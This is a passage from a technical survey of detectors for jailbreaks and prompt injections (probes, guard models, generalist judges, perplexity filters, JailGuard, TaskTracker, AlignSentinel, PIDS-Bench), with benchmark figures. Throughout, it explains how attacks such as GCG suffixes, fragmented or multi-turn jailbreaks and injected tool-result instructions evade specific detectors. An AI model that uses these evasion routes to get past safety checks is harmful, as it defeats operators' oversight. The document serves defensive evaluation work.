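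The model has to compute $h$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Some related detectors need more because they use gradients, which measure how a small change to the model's input or parameters would affect its output. GradSafe, for example, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and checks whether the resulting gradients resemble those from unsafe prompts. Gradient Cuff, which also uses gradients, had one of the two longest delays among the detectors in Wang and colleagues' tests.

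An attack that produces unfamiliar activations can get past a probe, whatever its wording. Changing the protected model can also break the probe, because the weights $w$ are fitted to one network. An operator who replaces the model needs a new probe, whereas Prompt Guard would still work.

### Guard models

Guard models focus on the harmful request. Llama Guard, an early example, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe and name the category of harm. In the role-play jailbreak, it should recognise the prohibited request even if it has never seen the story before. However, it must have learned what harmful requests look like, and it will miss harms that its policy leaves out.

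Disguising the harmful request works better against a guard model than changing the exploit used to deliver it. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that split the request into innocuous parts, encode it or translate it. Llama Guard has the usual advantage of an output detector because it can read the model's response as well as the prompt.

Wang and colleagues' results make the advantage of reading responses look larger than it is. In their test on hand-written jailbreaks, Llama Guard let 56.3% through when it read prompts and 6.1% when it read responses. But the second figure appears to count only harmful responses that the guard missed, and without a detector, the model gave harmful responses to just 7.8% of these attacks. Reading responses therefore reduced the share of successful attacks from 7.8% to 6.1%, about a fifth. WildGuard, a later guard model that also records whether the response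 was a refusal, reduced it to 2.0%.

Attacks that develop over a conversation are even harder to detect. X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents to plan such an attack and revise it in response to the model's answers. At least 95% of these attacks succeeded against each of Llama Guard, WildGuard and a third guard model, GuardReasoner, even though all three had access to the conversation and read the responses.

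Llama Guard has about 25 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard, so it needs much more memory. Its delay when reading prompts was negligible on the powerful processors that Wang and colleagues used. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Its prompt-reading version had the lowest average attack success rate in the comparison, but also used the most memory and had one of the longest delays.

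A related approach trains classifiers on examples generated from a written policy, which makes it easier to add a new kind of harm.

### Generalist judges

An operator can ask a capable general-purpose model to assess the prompt without training it specially for the task. The model may never have been trained on jailbreaks labelled for this purpose, though its ordinary training data probably included text about them. It relies on its general understanding of harm and manipulation, and the operator's instruction determines which of the two it looks for. If the instruction covers both, the model should flag the role-play jailbreak for its manipulative story as well as its harmful request.

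Small differences in a detector's instructions can greatly affect what it catches. SelfDefend runs a second language model alongside the protected one. Its direct version immediately looks for a harmful request, while its intent version first summarises the user's aim. Wang and colleagues tested both on DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments. Summarising the fragments makes their purpose harder to overlook, and the intent version let through 13% of these attacks, compared with 59% for the direct version.

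The direct version also flagged 22.1% of the harmless but toxic-sounding prompts in the OR-Bench collection. Checking the prompt while the protected model generates its answer adds little delay, but the operator still has to pay for a second language model.

Which attacks a judge can detect depends on the question it is given. After each step an agent takes, Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a judge the user's goal, a record of the earlier steps and the latest action, and asks whether the action serves the goal. This is a sensible way to look for injections, but it would be a poor way to catch the role-play jailbreak, because the user wants the prohibited material and producing it serves that goal.

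A judge also needs to be a fairly strong model. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' tests on hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5% when the judge was Llama 4 Maverick. Judges with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters produced many more false alarms. In one example from the paper, two checks with Maverick took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, around ten times as long as a Prompt Guard scan.

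The judge is also a language model, and it reads text that an attacker may control, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. Chennabasappa and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping raw tool results out of the judge's input and scanning that input with Prompt Guard first. Neither measure would help much against a newly worded jailbreak in an ordinary chat, because the judge has to read the user's message to assess it.

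### Perplexity checks

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. Calculating perplexity requires no jailbreak examples, but an operator needs some to choose a sensible threshold.

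Perplexity checks suit attacks such as GCG, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications, includes two tests based on perplexity. Jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*. The toolkit calculates perplexity with GPT-2 large, an old and relatively small language model, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*.

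NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the code reference page, defines the two tests. One of them, *prefix and suffix perplexity*, flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end is above a threshold, which is 1,845.65 in NVIDIA's example configuration. Checking the ends separately is important because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 33, even though the suffix alone is far over the threshold.

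The other test, *length per perplexity*, divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. This picks out long, predictable text rather than gibberish, so it might well flag the role-play story. If length is counted in characters, a fluent 3,000-character prompt with a perplexity of 20 scores 150, while a 200-character question with the same perplexity scores 10. But a 3,000-character essay that a student pastes in for proofreading could also score 150, because the test cannot recognise role-play. It works to the extent that jailbreaks are long and ordinary prompts are short, and an attacker can evade it by cutting the story in half.

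Attacks written in normal language also get past the more common check for high perplexity. Wang and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests. The filter let through 62% of GCG attacks and every attack of the eight other types they tested.

### Tests with altered inputs

A jailbreak template may stop working after small changes, because its author has often adjusted the wording until the model complied. But a harmless question usually gets much the same answer with a typo in it. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to detect attacks without having to recognise their wording.

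JailGuard makes $N$ altered copies of the prompt, usually eight, by inserting or deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, translating the text and so on. It sends all of them to the protected model and converts each response into a list of numbers. It then calculates the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of responses and rescales each row of the table so that it sums to 1:

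$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}}.$$

$Q_i$ describes how response $i$ relates to all the others. JailGuard compares these descriptions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

If any $D_{ij}$ reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5, the prompt counts as an attack.

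Suppose JailGuard makes four copies of the role-play jailbreak. Three get identical refusals, and the fourth gets a harmful answer whose similarity to the refusals is 0.2. The divergence between a refusal and the harmful answer is then about 0.72, far above the threshold. If four copies of the bread question get answers with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, the divergence is about 0.0007. If all four copies of the jailbreak failed, the responses would be similar and the divergence small, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags any prompt whose responses all contain a refusal phrase.

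JailGuard has trouble with harmless requests that have many good answers. Four poems on the same subject with a similarity of 0.6 would give a divergence of about 0.07, so JailGuard would flag the request. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of just over 80% on harmless inputs, so nearly a fifth of them cause false alarms. The overall accuracy on text is 86.14%.

JailGuard may also miss reliable jailbreaks, because if every copy succeeds, the answers may be similar and contain no refusals. If each copy succeeds independently with probability $r$, all eight succeed with probability $r^8$, which is 0.4% for $r = 0.5$ but 66% for $r = 0.95$. JailGuard should therefore be better at catching fragile attacks than the robust ones that an operator most wants to stop.

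The method also takes a lot of compute, since the protected model must generate several full responses for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the copies from eight to four didn't lower accuracy much. SmoothLLM, an earlier design, also alters copies of the prompt, but it counts refusal phrases instead of measuring how much the responses differ. It doesn't detect injections well, because a model that follows an injected instruction is unlikely to refuse either before or after the alteration.

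JailGuard depends partly on known attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using 15 attack types, and they warn that its performance may not carry over to others.

### Rewording the jailbreak

Now suppose someone rewrites the role-play story with a different character and setting and none of the template's phrases, but leaves the prohibited request as it was. The designs should respond as follows:

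| Design | Should it still flag the prompt? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase rules | No | The phrases are gone |
| Similarity search | Possibly | The new story may be close enough in meaning to the old one |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | Possibly | It may have learned from many stories about characters without rules |
| Probe | Possibly | The activations may still reflect the harmful request or the role-play |
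| Guard model | Yes | The request hasn't changed |
| Generalist judge | Yes | It can recognise the request, and probably the purpose of the story |
| Perplexity check | Only by luck | The result depends on length and fluency |
| Altered inputs | Yes, if the new story is fragile | Some copies will fail and others will succeed |

Whether a text encoder or a probe generalises beyond known jailbreak templates depends on how varied its training examples were, which an operator usually can't tell from the outside.

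If the attacker instead keeps the old story and disguises the request, the phrase rules work again, and the encoder should still recognise the template. The guard model may miss the attack when it reads the prompt, and so may a judge that looks only for harmful requests. Combining a form detector with a content detector therefore forces the attacker to change both the story and the request while keeping a jailbreak that works on the model. A detector that reads the response has an advantage over both because the attacker needs a usable answer, although they can ask for it in code or collect it in pieces over several conversations.

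## How are prompt-injection classifiers built, and why do they block harmless text?

Prompt-injection classifiers differ mainly in how much context they use, because whether an instruction such as "Forward the invoice to accounts" is an attack depends on where it appears and what the user asked for.

### Text-only classifiers

The simplest learned prompt-injection classifier, like the simplest learned jailbreak detector, is a text encoder fine-tuned on labelled examples. The security company ProtectAI and deepset, which makes tools for building language-model applications, have released such classifiers based on Microsoft's DeBERTa encoder.

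Wording is a good clue to an attack that openly cancels earlier instructions, but a much poorer clue to other attacks. Munirathinam tested an open-source detector on three public collections of injections that weren't used to design it, and pattern matching peaked at about 35–45% on the subtle indirect injections.

A learned classifier can do better than this if its training data is good enough, which is the idea behind *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with who runs the detector, since that determines the text it has to check. An application developer sends the model a fixed instruction followed by some data. A model provider such as OpenAI receives such text from many applications, plus an enormous volume of ordinary chat. The paper treats all chat as free of injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves and there is no application to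 subvert. A provider's detector must therefore produce almost no false alarms on chat.

PromptShield takes in the whole string $s \,\|\, u$, the trusted instructions followed by the untrusted text, so it could in principle compare an instruction in the data with the application's task. But many of the training attacks add an unrelated task to the data, so a classifier can do well on them by detecting a second instruction, without checking whether it fits the application's task.

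Jacob and colleagues generated most of the attacks from four recipes. The plainest adds a bare instruction. The others add a phrase that cancels the earlier instructions, a fake answer that makes the original task look finished, or both. For the test set they used different source texts and different cancelling phrases, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the phrases. These are some of the true-positive rates:

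| Detector | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptShield, based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, based on DeBERTa (184 million) | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 7.1% | 0% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 2.0% | 0% |

The smaller PromptShield uses the same encoder as the two ProtectAI models, so its advantage over them must come from training. The larger base model accounts for the rest of the improvement. But the comparison favours PromptShield, because its training and test attacks were largely constructed in the same ways, and the other detectors were not trained for them. Jacob and colleagues also set every detector's threshold on the test data, and say they should have used separate validation data.

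At the strictest threshold, training a detector on chat as well as application data reduced its false-positive rate on chat from 0.32% to 0.06%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught in application data from 70.9% to 53.7%. A developer who screens only application data would be better off with a detector trained only on that data.

### Screening users and documents separately

An operator usually knows which channel a piece of text came through, and can pass that on to the detector. Microsoft's Prompt Shields takes the user's prompt and any documents as separate inputs and returns a separate result for each. A detector can then treat an instruction as normal when it comes from the user but suspicious when it appears in a document.

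Version 1 of Prompt Guard had a similar purpose, with its "injection" label meant for third-party text. Jacob and colleagues found that the classifier labelled "hello!" an injection, and after talking to its developers they used the "jailbreak" label for their tests. A greeting in the middle of a product database might be worth checking, but an operator who applied the "injection" label to chat would block users' ordinary greetings.

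Knowing the channel costs almost nothing and removes many false alarms, but it doesn't tell the detector what the user wants.

### Comparing the model before and after it reads

TaskTracker, the probe that the LLMail-Inject organisers used as one of their defences, takes the user's request into account. It checks the model's activations for what *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls *task drift*, in which the model starts with the user's task and picks up an additional one from outside text.

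Let $s$ now be the user's request and $u$ the retrieved text. TaskTracker places its input in a template $T$, which asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The software never lets the model write the list. It only records the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$ for the last token of the input, once with the request alone and once with the retrieved text added, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_l = h_l\big(T(s \,\|\, u)\big) - h_l\big(T(s)\big).$$

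A simple probe then computes $\sigma(w \cdot \Delta_l + b)$, as in the jailbreak probes described earlier. The subtraction removes much of the variation due to the user's own request. If the user asks for a summary of an email that only describes a meeting, the model has the same task before and after reading it. If the email also contains an instruction, the model may represent two tasks, and $\Delta_l$ should be different.

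Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on Wikipedia paragraphs with harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, inserted into them. They kept jailbreaks and malicious instructions out of the training data and used them for testing. The best probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on all six language models the researchers tried. On the same kind of test data, one probe reached 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Prompt Guard.

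On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, including long documents and unusual encodings, TaskTracker's score fell to 0.934, while Prompt Shields scored 0.959. Prompt Shields had the advantage of training on similar data, and TaskTracker's score rose to 0.989 after it was retrained on that data. All of these figures are AUCs, which are weak evidence of how many attacks any of the three would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

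TaskTracker's probe flags harmless text partly because of its training labels. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in the data as drift, whether or not it is malicious, because they hold that a model should never execute data. The probe therefore flagged a second question about the paragraph the user had asked about, even though the question was harmless and on topic. TaskTracker uses the user's task as a point of comparison, but doesn't judge whether an instruction would help with it.

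A probe on a model's internal activations can tell some instructions from ordinary prose. In one test, the attacks told the model to answer a question, while the harmless versions contained the same question as part of the text, followed by its answer. A probe on one of the later layers separated the two with an AUC of 0.997. A probe on an early layer reached only 0.577, which suggests that wording alone was not enough to tell them apart.

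Harmless documents that contain many instructions are harder to classify. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked a model to summarise 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, which are full of users' instructions. A second version of TaskTracker measured the distance between the model's states before and after it read each text. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean text, 1.15 for the conversations and 1.57 for attacks, so a threshold that caught most attacks might well flag some of the harmless conversations. When the researchers added a strong warning to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the average for the conversations fell to 0.54.

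They conclude that TaskTracker responds to instructions the model is likely to attend to. That would make it more useful than a detector that responds to every imperative verb, and it gives operators an easy way to reduce false alarms. But the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so an alarm doesn't mean the attack would have worked.

*PIShield* (2025) also uses a model's internal features to classify injections, and has the same difficulty with instructions that legitimately belong in the data. The paper describes the line between harmless and malicious instructions as often ambiguous.

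TaskTracker needs fairly little compute because it generates no text. It requires one pass over the user's request, another over the full input, and access to the model's activations. An operator who uses a closed model could run a smaller open model alongside it just for detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

### Does the instruction conflict with the task?

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors should stop treating every instruction in the data as an attack. Their detector compares the input with the *higher-priority instruction*, then gives the input one of three labels. The higher-priority instruction is the user's request when the input is a tool result, and the system prompt when the input is the user's message.

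In one of their examples, a user asks a shopping assistant what promotions a website has on fashion items. A tool returns a message about a 20% discount. The label depends on what else the message contains:

| What the tool result adds | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Non-instruction |
| Advice to check the product pages for discount codes | Aligned instruction |
| A request for the expensive items that people nearby have put on their wish lists | Misaligned instruction |

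A detector that looks for any instruction should flag both of the last two, while AlignSentinel is meant to flag only the request about wish lists.

AlignSentinel takes its features from *attention*. As a language model processes a token, components called attention heads compute weights that determine how much each earlier token influences it. For each token of the tool result, AlignSentinel records the weights on every token of the user's request. A 12-token request and a 40-token tool result give 480 pairs. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, each pair $(i, j)$ has 1,024 weights, which form a list $z_{ij}$.

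The classifier needs an input of fixed size, however long the texts are. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages the lists over all pairs,

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|u|\,|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|u|} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{ij},$$

and passes the result to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each label. The other version first puts every $z_{ij}$ through a small encoder and then averages the outputs. This makes it less likely that a short injected request will disappear into the average of a long and otherwise harmless tool result. Jia and colleagues found that it generally worked better.

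On average, tokens in misaligned inputs attended less to the higher-priority instruction than tokens in the other two kinds of input. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, both versions had false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% in all eight areas tested, from coding to shopping.

These results look better than they are, at least for tool results. Jia and colleagues also trained a DeBERTa classifier on the same data but gave it only the tool result, without the user's request. It had a false-positive rate of at most 3%, missed at most 17% of attacks, and made no errors in four of the eight areas. A detector can't have needed the user's request to recognise these attacks if this one did so well without it. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and the injected requests probably had a recognisable style or subject.

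The other half of the benchmark, where the user's message agrees with or contradicts a rule in the system prompt, is better evidence that context helps. If the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops, a request for code without endless loops is aligned, and a message saying such loops are fine is misaligned. On this half, the text-only classifier had false-positive rates of up to 25% and missed up to 72% of the misaligned messages, while AlignSentinel's error rates stayed at 1% or below.

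AlignSentinel also performed fairly well on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions that other researchers had already built. With Qwen3-8B, its better version had false-positive and false-negative rates of 3% and 4% on conflicts with the system prompt, and made almost no errors on tool results.

The three labels still don't cover everything in a normal inbox. Suppose the user asks for a summary, and a real supplier's email asks for the invoice to go to accounts. The supplier isn't trying to override the user's request, but the email doesn't support it either. Jia and colleagues' definition seems to make the email a "non-instruction" input, even though it contains an instruction. If a classifier's training examples for that label were all tool results without instructions, it isn't clear how it would classify this email.

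An instruction can also fit the user's task and still be an attack. If the user asks the assistant to process the morning's invoices, a fraudster's instruction to forward a fake one fits that request. Catching the fraud requires checking the sender or the invoice, because comparing the instruction with the user's request would not reveal it.

### Checking the agent's actions

An operator can also check what the agent does after reading a document, rather than screening the document itself, as AlignmentCheck does in Chennabasappa and colleagues' LlamaFirewall. AlignmentCheck doesn't have to tell the real supplier's email from the fraudster's. It should raise an alarm if the agent starts to forward the invoice after reading either email, but not if the agent only summarises the email.

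Even with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, the false-positive rate of 2.5% is high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. There is also less to check when an attack changes only what the assistant tells the user. If a web page gets a shopping assistant to recommend one brand, the action is still "recommend a product", which is what the user asked for. A document classifier is more likely to catch this attack.

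### Over-defence

Over-defence means blocking harmless text because it resembles an attack. As the invoice example shows, one cause is that harmless text can contain instructions. Emails, manuals and recipes are full of instructions to human readers. Tools also produce them, such as the grammar checker Jia and colleagues mention, which tells a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences.

Writing about security is another source of false positives. An article on prompt injection has to quote some attacks, and a developer asking for help protecting a chatbot will probably mention system prompts and instructions to disregard them. If those words appear mostly in attacks in the training data, a classifier can get most of its training examples right by flagging the words, without learning to distinguish using an attack phrase from discussing it.

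The NotInject dataset tests for this shortcut with harmless inputs that contain words common in injections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that NotInject's creators proposed a change to training that makes detectors less dependent on such words, and warned that the dataset may underestimate over-defence on realistic prompts. They had generated the inputs around the trigger words, whereas people mention security in many ways.

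### What PIDS-Bench tests

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure missed attacks and false alarms together. It has a main collection of 35,000 prompts, split into training, validation and test sets, and five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, mostly because they discuss security or how language models behave
- 405 attacks disguised with swapped, look-alike or invisible characters
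- 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and coding, half of them attacks
- 1,998 prompts in altered formats, half of them attacks
- 2,297 prompts that cover six types of attack in more equal numbers, plus harmless prompts.

The sets are frozen, and Shire and Kim published a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can check that later results use the same data.

For the first stress set, Shire and Kim took 872 prompts from public collections, choosing them by topic and without regard to whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 themselves to be as difficult as possible. A second person independently relabelled a sample of 200 from the whole set and, in 199 cases, agreed with the original label on whether the prompt was harmless.

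They tested seven detectors. They trained three of them on the main collection: a linear classifier that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, and fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and DeBERTa, both text encoders. Two were ready-made injection classifiers, ProtectAI's version 2 and another called DeBERTa-PI. The last two, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, have broader purposes. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, or the default setting for Llama Guard:

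| Detector | F1 on the main test set | Flagged: harmless prompts from public collections | Flagged: harmless prompts written for the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
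| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The F1 scores favour the first three detectors because their training data came from the same sources as the test set, which makes their false alarms more striking. DeBERTa, for example, has a nearly perfect F1 score and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, but it flagged almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

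Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard had fewer false alarms than most of the others partly because they flagged fewer inputs overall. They caught 37% and 42% of the attacks in the main test set, respectively. Neither is purely an injection detector, so these low detection rates aren't surprising.

Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-defence, since the two broader detectors did better than the three they trained. But ProtectAI's model, a specialised injection classifier, had the lowest false-positive rate of the seven on prompts from public collections, while still catching 86% of the attacks in the main test set. The particular training data seems to matter more than the specialisation.

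ProtectAI's results also depend heavily on the test. Its version 2 had an AUC of 0.974 on PIDS-Bench but only 0.705 in Jacob and colleagues' comparison. The two tests use different attacks, and Jacob and colleagues' application inputs include the developer's instructions as well as the data. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

### Why changing the threshold didn't help

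An operator who gets too many false alarms would normally raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1, in small steps, for the three detectors they had trained. They looked for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the security-related prompts from public collections.

The F1 requirement is more demanding than this false-alarm target, which is not especially strict. Even a detector with no false alarms on the main test set would have to catch about 90% of the attacks there to reach an F1 of 0.95.

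Shire and Kim trained each detector five times with different random starting points. No threshold in any run brought the false-positive rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. With F1 in that range, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the linear classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

In one DeBERTa run, 32.1% of all the harmless prompts in the stress set scored 0.9 or higher, which means the classifier was confident they were attacks, and 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower. Few scored in between, so a moderate change in the threshold would have made little difference. An operator who raised it far enough to let the high-scoring prompts through would also miss many real attacks.

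This result covers only the detectors that Shire and Kim trained. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's model met the false-positive condition, but its F1 of 0.904 was below the required 0.95. Lowering the threshold raised its F1 only to 0.929 and increased false alarms on the whole stress set from 21.6% to 32.2%.

### Which words and formats caused the false alarms

The linear classifier is simple enough to inspect, and the words that pushed its score towards "injection" included "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines". A request to explain why a particular attack phrase is risky scored 0.717. Asking for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks scored 0.850, so the classifier would have blocked a request from someone trying to prevent prompt injection.

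For comparison, Shire and Kim included a list of fixed phrases, which did even worse. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts in the stress set.

What the encoders learned is less clear. Among prompts from public collections, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those that contained certain explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest. The source of the prompts also mattered, even after Shire and Kim controlled for such wording. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, a set of instructions that people wrote for training models.

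One possible reason is how Shire and Kim prepared the training data. They had GPT-4o-mini reword every harmless training prompt, but the LMSYS prompts in the stress set are verbatim. A detector that learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmless text might flag prompts that real people typed. Shire and Kim didn't test this explanation. If it is right, detectors trained on unedited prompts would raise fewer false alarms.

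Changing the format of harmless prompts led to more false positives. Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from the first stress set in JSON, a common format for tool results, and DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them. It flagged 79.6% when they padded the prompts with other text, and 91.8% when they added an opening that looked like a system prompt. The original prompts were already difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary tool results. But DeBERTa-PI flagged every harmless prompt in an altered format, which is hard to excuse even with difficult prompts.

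The detectors had different problems across the four specialist subjects. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks in the coding prompts. On legal text it caught nearly all attacks but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages, with large differences between training runs. The linear classifier had almost the same false-positive rate on legal text and caught 91.6% of the coding attacks. An operator who looked only at a combined F1 score would miss these differences.

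The three trained detectors did better on the disguised attacks, catching between 96% and 99% of them. But their training data included similar disguises, so these results don't show that they could detect attacks disguised in new ways.

### Adding harder examples

The obvious remedy for over-defence is to train on more harmless text that resembles attacks. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such prompts, added them to the training data and retrained the two encoders. The false-positive rates changed as follows:

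| Detector | Harmless prompts written for the test | Harmless prompts from public collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

Shire and Kim found that DeBERTa's performance hardly changed on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's improved somewhat, but the change was not statistically significant across the five training runs. If they had tested only on the prompts they wrote, they would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

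The encoders seem to have learned what Shire and Kim's own prompts look like rather than the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the new prompts gave similar results on the public collections. But even 419 is a small addition to a training set of about 27,000, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from a much larger or more varied set. Shire and Kim also didn't try adding real prompts from the same kinds of public sources, the approach most likely to work.

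### What the rates mean for an operator

These are stress sets, and their false-positive rates are not estimates of what would happen in use. Shire and Kim selected or wrote the prompts to provoke false alarms. The effect on an application depends on how much of its traffic is of this kind. If that share is $r$, and the detector flags a share $f_h$ of the difficult prompts and $f_o$ of ordinary harmless ones, then its overall false-positive rate is

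$$f = r f_h + (1 - r) f_o.$$

If $f_h$ is 31.4% and $f_o$ is 1.2% for DeBERTa, the overall rate in a general chatbot where 1% of harmless prompts are about security would be about 1.5%, only slightly above the 1.2% without those prompts. In a support tool for security engineers where half of the prompts are about security, the rate would be about 16%, and the tool would be close to unusable.

An operator who is worried only about indirect injection could prevent many of these false alarms by screening retrieved documents but not the user's own messages. Of the 872 prompts from public collections, 664 came from LMSYS, where people were typing directly to chatbots. Under Jacob and colleagues' approach, such prompts can't contain injections.

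That doesn't help an assistant that has to summarise an article about prompt injection, because the quoted attacks are in a retrieved document. A detector that used the user's request might recognise that the quotations are part of what the user asked about, but none of the seven detectors in PIDS-Bench receives the request as a separate input. The closest evidence is TaskTracker's result on the ChatGPT conversations, where a strong warning to the model brought the average distance back to normal. But those conversations were full of ordinary requests, whereas an article on prompt injection contains text that someone wrote to make a model obey.

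## What happens when one detector is given both jobs?

An operator whose assistant chats with users and reads their mail has to deal with both jailbreaks and injections. One detector for both would be simpler to run than two. Two studies from 2026 tested the same detectors on both attacks. No detector in either study caught most jailbreaks and most injections without flagging a lot of harmless text.

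### Detection rates by type of attack

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, published the first comparison as a workshop paper. He ran a range of detectors on public datasets of about 105,000 prompts. The table gives the share of each type of attack that each detector flagged. The false-positive rates were measured on harmless emails and ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | False-positive rate |
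| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Generalist judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard did well on plain harmful requests, which it was trained to recognise, but caught far fewer jailbreaks. A jailbreak normally contains a harmful request too, so disguising the request seems to work on the guard model as well as on the models it protects.

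ProtectAI built its classifier to detect prompt injection, but the classifier's detection rate was about nine times as high for jailbreaks as for indirect injections. An operator therefore can't tell from a detector's name which attacks it will catch. Perhaps most of the attacks in the classifier's training data openly cancel earlier instructions, as jailbreaks often do but a polite request hidden in an email does not.

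The deepset classifier has the highest detection rates in the table, but it is useless at this setting because it also flags 82.4% of benign inputs. Flagging 82.4% of all inputs at random would catch the same share of every type of attack.

Three of the detectors (Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's and deepset's) also flagged all of the roughly 10,000 attempts to extract a password from a model. Every attempt came with the same system prompt, which included an instruction never to reveal the password. The detectors received that prompt too, so it may have triggered the flags rather than the attempts themselves.

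The false-positive rates here were measured on fairly easy text. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of these harmless inputs, but 10.2% of the harder harmless inputs from public collections in PIDS-Bench.

Fomin's probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and he tested it only on datasets he had left out of its training. The other detectors may have trained on some of these public datasets, which would favour them. He compared the probe with three of these detectors at equal false-positive rates. At a rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and 60.4% of indirect injections, about twice as many as Llama Guard, though only 63.9% of plain harmful requests. At 0.4%, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks and 20.5% of indirect injections, well below Prompt Guard 2. This last result contradicts Fomin's claim in his introduction that probes do best at detecting indirect injection when false-positive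 rates are equal.

The probe's best result is on InjecAgent, the dataset of injections in tool results, where it caught 99.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 6.8%. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard could not process that dataset's format. But all the InjecAgent examples are attacks, and the harmless datasets consist of emails and ordinary prompts, so the 6.8% doesn't measure how often the probe would flag a normal tool result.

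### One judge with four instructions

The generalist judge's 7.1% on indirect injections looks hopeless, but it depends heavily on what Fomin asked the judge to do. He tried four instructions on a smaller set of about 10,000 prompts:

| Instruction to the judge | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
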